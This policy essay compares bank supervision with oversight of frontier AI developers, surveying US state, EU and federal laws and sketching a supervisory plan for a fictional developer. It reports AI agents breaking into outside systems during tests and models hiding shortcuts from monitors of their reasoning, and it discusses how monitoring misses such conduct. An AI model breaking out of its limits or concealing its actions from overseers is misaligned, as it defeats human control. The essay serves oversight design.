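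A supervisor's mandate can also expand. Officials who can see everything inside an AI company may face pressure to deal with privacy, discrimination and job losses. These may deserve attention, but each new task takes time away from rare and severe dangers. The founding law could assign those subjects to other agencies and require the legislature's approval for any addition to the supervisor's mandate.

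Leaks could be worse than in banking, because a stolen model is itself dangerous. Wills warns that supervisors could become a target for hackers, and *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a critical post on the blog A Plebe's Site, doubts that the US government could protect the companies' secrets from China. Supervisors can reduce the risk by examining models on the developer's premises and never taking copies of the weights. They would still remember sensitive information and have it in their notes, so they should ask only for the secrets they need. For example, they may need to know how a training method affects a model's behaviour, but not every detail of the method.

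### Which banking tools would work

Bank supervision tools that help officials learn about a firm and control its next step transfer best to frontier AI developers, and those that rely on money to measure or absorb the danger transfer worst.

| Banking tool | Use for AI developers | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Access to documents, staff and meetings | Transfers | Access must include test records, agents' activity logs and unreleased models |
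| Dedicated supervisory team | Transfers | Members need technical skills and strict security checks |
| Operating agreement | Transfers | Conditions should focus on security, testing and internal use |
| Supervisory non-objection | Transfers | It must come before risky training or internal use, as well as before release |
| Horizontal examination | Transfers | With so few firms, a practice they all share may still be unsafe |
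| Minimum capital | Needs a substitute | Safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable, though these absorb no losses |
| CAMELS rating | Needs a substitute | Scores for security, containment, monitoring and management |
| Stress test | Needs a substitute | Independent attempts to steal a model or make it escape |
| Growth trigger | Needs a substitute | A review when a model gains a dangerous capability or more autonomy |
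| Automatic action when capital falls | Needs a substitute | A pause after a defined event, such as an agent leaving its test environment |
| Plan for orderly closure | Needs a substitute | A plan to stop running agents and keep the weights secure |
| Risk weights based on past losses | Does not transfer | No record of severe losses exists |
| Deposit insurance | Does not transfer | There are no deposits to repay, and money can't reverse the worst harms |
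| Emergency loans from the central bank | Does not transfer | A shortage of cash is not the main danger |

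## What AI laws let supervisors do

As of early December 2026, most AI laws give officials little access to frontier AI developers and little control over what the developers do next. The table compares New York's and California's laws with the European Union's, which gives officials the most access and control.

| Power | New York (from 1 January 2027) | California (since January 2026) | European Union (enforceable since August 2026) |
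|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Yes, renewed every two years | No | Developer must notify the Commission of its most capable models |
| Regular reports | Published safety framework, and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Same | Technical documents, kept up to date |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| Information on demand | No express power, but the office can write reporting rules | No | Yes |
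| Entry to the firm's offices | No | No | No |
| Testing by officials | No | No | Yes, with access to the model |
| Approval before release | No | No | No |
| Conditions for one firm | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Fees from developers | Yes | No | No |

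### New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer it within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. No other US law places oversight of AI developers so close to bank supervisors.

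The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. California's vetoed SB 1047 used the same figure, but New York also counts later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

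Most of the duties fall only on large developers, with size measured by revenue. A start-up with no revenue could therefore spend billions of dollars of its investors' money on a dangerous model without having to register. A test based on research spending, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would cover such a firm.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must give names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, plus anything else the office requires. This requirement to file differs from a licence because the statute gives the office no grounds to refuse a company that fills in the form truthfully. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November (SUNY, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute*, 2026).

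Large developers must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. Every three months they must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is probably the most valuable document for a supervisor, because it can cover models the public doesn't know about. But it arrives slowly. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so officials might not learn of a danger the developer assessed in early January until 30 April.

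### What counts as an incident

All frontier developers, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If nobody has been harmed, an incident counts only if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls, the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

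It isn't clear whether OpenAI would have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. No deaths or injuries are known. OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The company could argue that the exception for tests applied, but state lawyers could answer that a test of hacking skill isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer. The 72-hour limit might not have helped much, since OpenAI didn't understand what had happened until July.

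This is a serious weakness if supervisors have to learn from near misses. But the law lets members of the public report suspected incidents, so an employee or a hacked company could tell the office about one that the developer chose not to report.

### Whether the office can examine a developer

Under the RAISE Act, the office can review the reports it receives, pass them to other authorities and, from 2028, publish a yearly report. The Act gives it no power to enter a developer's premises, question its staff, inspect its systems or test its models. Each large developer must name someone to receive the office's inquiries, but the Act does not require the developer to answer them. The department's powers to examine banks come from New York's Banking Law. The legislature put the RAISE Act in the General Business Law and did not extend those powers to AI developers.

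In December 2025 the governor's office said that the new body would "assess large frontier developers", according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. But under the final text, the department assesses developers only for the fees they owe.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul first signed required developers to make unredacted safety protocols available to the state's homeland security division and attorney general, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final version lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. The developer must keep the full text for five years but has no express duty to show it to the office.

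The office could recover some of this access by writing rules. The statute authorises any rules needed to implement it, including extra reporting requirements, such as information after an incident. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, a law firm memo, notes that California's law gives its agency no comparably broad power. New York could probably require a regular list of the models a developer uses internally, or the test results behind each quarterly summary. A rule that let officials enter a laboratory or delay a model would be much easier to challenge in court, because the statute provides for neither.

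### Penalties

The attorney general, rather than the office, can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The office can charge $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file a disclosure statement. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the $1 million and $3 million penalties don't apply to them.

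One violation is a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. This makes the company's promises enforceable, much as Anchorage's operating agreement did. But the OCC wrote Anchorage's terms, while an AI developer writes its own and can keep them vague, which makes them easier to meet. It can also weaken them later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### Staff, budget and the state's testing centre

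DIGIT is still small. On 21 September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The department already had staff working on the law who had experience in technology regulation and cybersecurity, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that more would join over the following weeks and months.

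According to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, New York budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and a compliance team but had not said how large the office would be. At $400,000 per person, that would pay for at most 26 people, if none of it went to computer systems. Permanent teams at eight developers would need 160. The current budget may be enough for staff to read documents and chase missing ones, but not to do much more.

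Funding need not limit the office for long, because the law makes large developers cover all its direct and indirect costs. If eight companies shared $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.3 million a year. The statute requires "pro rata" shares but doesn't define how to calculate them. A formula based on revenue might leave the office dependent on one or two companies for funding, though they couldn't switch to a friendlier supervisor as Washington Mutual could.

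New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will test advanced AI systems. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says the centre will also help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. This could solve part of the expertise problem, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* points out that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. It can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

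New York's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Its lawyers may be able to demand documents, but probably only when they suspect a violation.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the model for New York's final text. The two laws have the same requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports and the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California does not require developers to register or pay fees. They send incident reports and quarterly summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law firm Jones Walker contrasts this with New York's choice of a financial regulator known for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. An emergency agency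 may be good at responding to disasters, but it has little experience questioning companies that seem to be doing well.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These protections matter more when officials can't go inside the firm, because employees may be the only people who can tell them that a report is misleading. Officials still have to wait for someone to come forward.

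Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day as New York's law and has similar requirements. From 2028 it also adds what the lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, describes as an annual independent compliance audit. An auditor can discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run, which a government office could not learn from reading the published framework. But a compliance audit doesn't establish that the promised tests were good enough. The auditor's independence also depends on who chooses and pays it, as the UK's experience with skilled persons showed.

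### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these laws that lets officials demand more than the standard documents. Its stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching that level. They must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

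These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. For models put on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can require a developer to hand over its technical documents and any other information needed to check compliance. If these aren't enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

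The developer may also offer commitments during these discussions, and the Commission can make them binding. Such commitments are the closest equivalent in any current AI law to a bank's operating agreement. They let officials set terms for one company's unusual problem without waiting for a general rule. However, officials can do this only after a concern has arisen, whereas the OCC can set conditions before a bank opens.

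A company that refuses the Commission access or ignores its orders faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than New York could fine it.

The Act has gaps besides its limited coverage of internal models. Its articles on general-purpose models don't mention entering a developer's offices or attending its meetings. Officials also have to justify an evaluation, whereas bank examiners visit on a schedule. The reporting duty is unclear too, as the RubyGems incident suggests. A 2025 code of practice fills in some details, including deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting incidents, but it is voluntary and Meta declined to sign. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

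### What Washington does without an AI statute

The United States has no federal law on frontier AI. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The White House's "SI Force" has since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

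The government can still stop a model by other means. Anthropic said that US export controls had forced it to halt access to two of its models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access resumed the next day (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Congress designed export controls to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so they don't give officials a supervisor's routine access to the firm. Much like the first US bank examiners, officials therefore have a drastic remedy but no established process for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need it.

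### Three proposals in Congress

Hashim and his colleagues compare three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. In Trahan's revised version it sets no binding federal safety standards.
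- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the regulator's approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

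The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, because evaluators inside a company could notice a danger before the company applied for anything. The MONITOR Act has the stronger checkpoint, but approval before release would come too late to prevent harm during internal use. A problem with the FRONTIER Act is that unelected officials would decide what is dangerous and how much risk is acceptable, without much guidance from Congress.

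Anthropic has circulated a much narrower draft. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from political retaliation, which is a real concern. But the imminence requirement suits dangers that officials can see coming. Like the US banking agencies' "likely" test, it is poorly suited to disasters that are improbable but enormous.

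A fifth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its definitions seem to exclude that break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents outside structured testing.

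According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before then. Trump has opposed measures that could hinder the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat agreed, an override would still need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

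### The federal challenge to state laws

In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. DWT thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation.

Developers face some inconsistent requirements, such as having to report incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. But both states require the same frameworks and transparency reports, so the burden is smaller than one would expect from the number of laws. New York can also accept incident reports made under an equally strict federal rule, if one is adopted.

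An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The administration has to win in court or persuade Congress, and Congress has been moving away from overriding state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws. Unless a court intervenes, New York's law will take effect on schedule.

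### Britain

Britain has no law that puts frontier AI developers under a supervisor. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed legislation to do so. Britain relies instead on its AI Security Institute, whose staff test models that developers choose to share, sometimes before release.

The British institute has technical experts and some access to unreleased models, but it can't compel a developer to cooperate or to delay a release. New York, by contrast, can fine a developer for a missing report but can't test the model the report describes. Voluntary access may work well while developers want the institute's advice, but it is least reliable when a developer expects bad results, which is when a supervisor would most need it.

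### Which regimes amount to supervision

Only the EU's regime clearly gives officials both the access and the discretion that define supervision, although they lack bank examiners' routine presence at firms. California's and Illinois's laws instead require firms to disclose information, and Illinois's audits will make some of those disclosures more reliable.

New York's law also mainly requires disclosure. Its office will receive confidential summaries on a schedule, but it has no express power to make a developer answer a follow-up question if a summary looks wrong. The office has several things a supervisor needs, including secure funding, a parent agency that knows how to examine firms, and the power to write rules. An amendment letting the office examine registered developers would do more to make it a supervisor than larger fines would.

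## A first-year supervisory plan for a frontier AI developer

Suppose a government sets up an office to supervise Merrow, a fictional AI developer with 3,000 employees. Merrow sells one model to the public and uses a more capable one internally, mostly to write software and help train its successor. The office has 12 staff: a head, a lawyer, a security officer and nine examiners. It may read any document, question any employee, test any model and stop work it considers too dangerous. No current law gives officials all of these powers. All figures for Merrow and the office are invented.

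METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed Anthropic several times in 2026, and its work is the best available guide to what such an office could learn in a year.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August edition's chapter on misalignment, in which models act on aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers saw the internal version of the report and nothing else. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

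The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause it, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also lowered their opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

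METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked there for just over eleven weeks, without payment, and held about fifteen interviews. According to passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data they saw included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, and staff surveys. Anthropic refused to share a few items it considered too sensitive.

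METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

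METR also found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it considered a higher figure than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

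In October, Anthropic began a closer arrangement with METR, separate from both reviews. Six METR staff now have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR may criticise those redactions in public.

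Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared this arrangement to resident examiners at large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that the comparison counts against the company. Large banks get whole teams with decades of practice, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

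Merrow's supervisors have twice as many people, but that is still fewer than the Federal Reserve has assigned to a single large bank, so they will have to leave privacy, copyright and consumer complaints to other agencies. They could begin with private material, since in both METR reviews it led METR to a less comfortable view than the public documents supported.

### The first information request

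In its first week, the office sends Merrow six requests. Merrow has five working days to answer the first and 30 days to answer the rest.

- **Models:** every model Merrow has trained in the past two years, released or not, with the date training finished, the teams that use it and the systems it can reach.
- **Risk reports:** the public and private versions of the latest one, with every difference marked.
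- **Incidents:** the original records of accidents and near misses, and a list of all test environments that could reach the internet, including who built them.
- **Monitoring:** which AI activity Merrow checks, which it doesn't, and every case it knows its monitoring missed.
- **Training:** any occasion on which Merrow rewarded or penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning.
- **Research speed:** test scores for internal models, computing use, and a list of research decisions that AI makes without a person's approval.

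The list of models comes first because a supervisor who knows only the products on sale may miss the most capable models. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

The office asks for original incident records because even an honest company's summary may be incomplete. Anthropic used an AI agent in its first search for unauthorised break-ins by its models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts in which the models had internet access. Anthropic's staff found the missing set while gathering files for METR, before METR's staff had read anything. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found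 nothing else as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, which is why Merrow has to name its partners.

The office asks about training to learn whether it can rely on a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. But if a developer penalises a model for describing a shortcut in its reasoning, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. An examiner who counted only admissions would then wrongly think the model had become more honest. If Merrow has ever trained a model this way, even by accident, the office should give little weight to reasoning that shows no misconduct and check what the model did.

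Officials can make the same mistake with a company. If the office punishes Merrow for every incident it reports, the number of reports will probably fall faster than the number of incidents. The office should therefore tell Merrow from the start that it will punish hiding a problem much more heavily than having one.

The 30-day answers should also include Merrow's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) offers a useful format, because it organises its chapter on misalignment around eight claims, one of which is that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The office asks Merrow for the best evidence for and against each of Merrow's claims, and for the names of any staff who disagreed.

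The European Commission could demand most of this from a developer whose models its rules cover, but New York's office could probably obtain only part of it.

### A map of four risks

The office sorts what it learns into four risks and decides what evidence would show that Merrow's account of each is wrong.

**Misuse** means that an outsider uses Merrow's models to make a weapon or break into computers. Merrow says its filters stop this, so the office needs people skilled enough to get past them. None of the 12 staff is a biologist. Anthropic has SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, review its work on biological weapons, but SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs approval to publish. Merrow's supervisors should hire their own specialists and decide for themselves what to publish.

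**Theft** means a government or criminal group copies the model's weights. Examiners list everyone who can reach the weights, check whether anyone could copy them alone, and hire a security firm to try to steal them. They should also test Merrow's suppliers, because an attacker will look for the easiest way in.

**Harmful conduct by models** includes break-ins, deception and sabotage that nobody asked for. The most important claim here is that Merrow would notice such conduct in time. METR's October review is a reason to doubt claims like this until someone has tested them.

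**Internal use for AI research** can make models more capable faster than the company can check them. The speed is hard to measure. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, while METR estimated that capabilities were improving only about twice as fast. Both could be right, since people may save time on tasks that weren't limiting the pace of research. But the gap is a good reason not to rely on staff surveys.

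### Dividing the staff's time

Twelve people working 1,600 hours each provide 19,200 hours. Management, legal work, training and the office's own security take 4,200. The office keeps another 3,000 for unscheduled work, which leaves 12,000 for the four risks.

It allocates these hours by multiplying three scores for each risk, as in the earlier example of five small firms. Each risk gets 1,000 base hours, plus 30 for each point of its combined score. The last 2,000 hours go to the two risks that officials understand least.

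| Risk | Harm (invented) | Inherent risk (invented) | Weakness of controls (invented) | Score | Extra hours for uncertainty (invented) | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Theft | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 | 0 | 2,350 |
| Harmful conduct by models | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 | 800 | 3,150 |
| Internal use for AI research | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 | 1,200 | 4,000 |

All four risks score 5 for harm because any of them could lead to a catastrophe, so the harm score doesn't help the office choose between them. The other scores are guesses, and the office should revise them after six months. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's research changed several times as it received more detailed information, and METR had spent eleven weeks on little else.

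METR's reviews also show what reviewers can do with such hours. Its study of research speed took about 1,100 hours, assuming a 40-hour week, so 4,000 hours should be enough to repeat a study of that size and follow up on the results. Finding holes in a monitoring system takes less time. METR's *Updates* describe one employee who spent three weeks, or about 120 hours, attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group, had similar success in three weeks at OpenAI.

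### Quarterly reviews

Each quarter, four examiners spend five weeks (800 hours in total) checking what has changed at Merrow since they wrote their description of it in the first month. They check which models exist, who uses them, what the models can access and how much the models do unsupervised. They then ask for every monitoring alert from a randomly chosen past week, so that Merrow can't prepare a good week in advance.

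The review covers the whole company because the greatest dangers may not coincide with a product launch. METR (2026) tested periodic assessments of companies and considered them much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

The office supervises only Merrow, so it needs outside information to compare Merrow with other developers. It could use METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked how much danger came from AI agents working inside each company. If Merrow answers the same question, the office can compare it with those four.

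New York's office has no express power to carry out a review like this one.

### The on-site review

In the fifth month, eight examiners begin six weeks of work at Merrow's offices (1,920 hours in total) to investigate whether Merrow would notice and stop a model that was working against it. By the fifth month, the examiners know enough to choose good tests, and there is still time to act on the results within the year.

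In the first week, the examiners pick Merrow's most important safety claims and learn how its monitoring works. Over the next three weeks, they plant 60 harmless imitations of bad conduct in the activity logs, such as an agent copying a password it doesn't need. Only two senior Merrow employees know about the test. The examiners record how many cases the company catches and how long it takes.

Suppose Merrow misses three of the 60, or 5 percent. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 12 percent (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). The result also applies only to conduct similar to what the examiners invented. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a capable model might do something that none of the examiners thought of.

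The examiners can't read everything themselves. The first stage of Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which its model Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, a person would need about 153,000 hours to read them, eight times the hours Merrow's supervisors have in a year. So the office needs AI to do most of the reading, preferably a model from another developer, since Merrow's own might share the faults the examiners are looking for. Examiners should read a random sample of the transcripts the AI dismissed.

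In the fifth week, the examiners interview engineers without their managers present. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews like these. In the last week, the examiners write up their findings and give Merrow the draft so that it can correct errors of fact. After Anthropic read METR's October review, METR made small corrections of this kind but didn't change its conclusions.

No current AI law lets officials enter a developer's offices for such a review.

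### Triggers for unscheduled work

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that could serve as a model for a change-of-business trigger. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as progress at twice the rate before AI sped up the work. Anthropic reported in August that it had not reached this threshold, then stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

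Supervisors missed this kind of change at Silvergate. Anthropic was still selling much the same kind of product, but the way it produced its models had changed. The threshold also has an advantage over a bank's capital triggers, because it applies when the company either observes or expects the change.

The threshold's weakness is that the company defines it, measures its own progress towards it and decides when it has crossed it. The August risk report also lists an updated version among the changes since the previous edition. A developer may have good reasons to change a definition, but Merrow should need the office's non-objection to do so, and should report under both the old and new definitions for two quarters.

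A precise limit would also lead to arguments. METR estimated that Anthropic's test scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. These estimates are too uncertain to justify basing a major decision on whether the figure is 1.97 or 2.

The office therefore opens a review when Merrow's best estimate reaches 1.5. At Anthropic, the private August estimate would have triggered a review almost three months before the company announced that it had met its threshold. Some reviews will prove unnecessary, but each takes about 200 hours and doesn't stop any work.

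Other events also start unscheduled work:

- Merrow plans to give a more capable model to its own staff, or to give an existing model access to new systems. It must give 14 days' notice.
- A model gets out of a test environment or into someone else's computers. Merrow must report this within 24 hours, even if it happened during a test and harmed nobody.
- Merrow changes a safety test soon after a bad result.
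- A senior safety employee leaves, or any employee reports a concern directly to the office.
- Merrow refuses a request or answers it late twice in a quarter.

The duty to give notice is the most important of these. When a developer finishes a new model every month or two, supervisors relying on quarterly reviews alone might find that Merrow had already replaced the model they last examined. None of the current laws requires official approval before a developer uses a model internally.

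### The escalation ladder

Bank supervisors often lost time because nobody had decided in advance what evidence would justify the next step. Merrow's supervisors write this down in the first month.

| Step | Evidence needed | Deadline (invented) | Closest current power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | A safety claim that Merrow hasn't supported | Answer in 5 working days | The EU can demand an answer |
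| Formal finding | A document or test showing a specific weakness | Plan in 10 working days, repair in 60 days | The EU can require a developer to reduce a risk |
| Restriction on one use of a model | A missed deadline, or a test showing that a safeguard doesn't work | In force in 3 days, until Merrow passes a new test | The EU can restrict a model on its market |
| Pause in training or internal use | A credible way for a model to cause severe harm before Merrow could stop it | In force in 24 hours, for up to 14 days unless renewed with written reasons | No clear power |
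| Emergency stop | Signs that a model is out of control or that someone is stealing the weights | Immediate, with review by a judge in 72 hours | No routine power |

METR's October conclusions show how the office might use the ladder. If an outside reviewer decided that Merrow's risk was low but its safety argument was inadequate, the office would issue a formal finding. A pause would be excessive, because no safeguard would have failed. But if the risk is low mainly because the model isn't very capable, the office can't rely on that conclusion once Merrow trains a more capable one. The office should therefore use the finding to bar Merrow from giving a more capable model wider access inside the company until Merrow has a better safety argument.

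If a weakness recurs, the office should escalate the case by one step. In May, METR reviewed the February edition of Anthropic's chapter on automated research and expected the company to revise the public text as a result (METR, 2026). In November, METR found fault with the August edition of the same chapter. If this happened at Merrow, the office would restrict a specific use of the model until an independent reviewer had checked the figures.

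A pause deliberately requires weaker evidence than US bank regulators now need to act against an unsafe practice, which is that harm is "likely". Suppose a 14-day pause would cost Merrow $300 million and the feared accident would cost $60 billion (both figures are invented). The pause is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than half a percentage point (0.3 ÷ 60 = 0.005). An accident with a 1 percent chance isn't likely, but it could still justify a two-week delay.

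Nobody can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent one, so an anxious official could justify almost any pause. That is why the pause requires written reasons and ends automatically, and why Merrow can appeal to someone outside the office. But officials who must publish their reasons may avoid using the power at all.

### Protecting secrets

The office can see far more than METR could publish, but this also makes its staff targets for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An office that held Merrow's weights would attract far more capable attackers.

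Examiners should therefore study models only on Merrow's premises and computers, and never copy the weights. They keep their detailed notes in a locked room there, on machines that aren't connected to the internet. Merrow must not be able to read or delete the notes, so the office holds the keys and brings its own machines. Only conclusions and short descriptions of the evidence leave the building. The security officer records who opened each file and checks the record every month.

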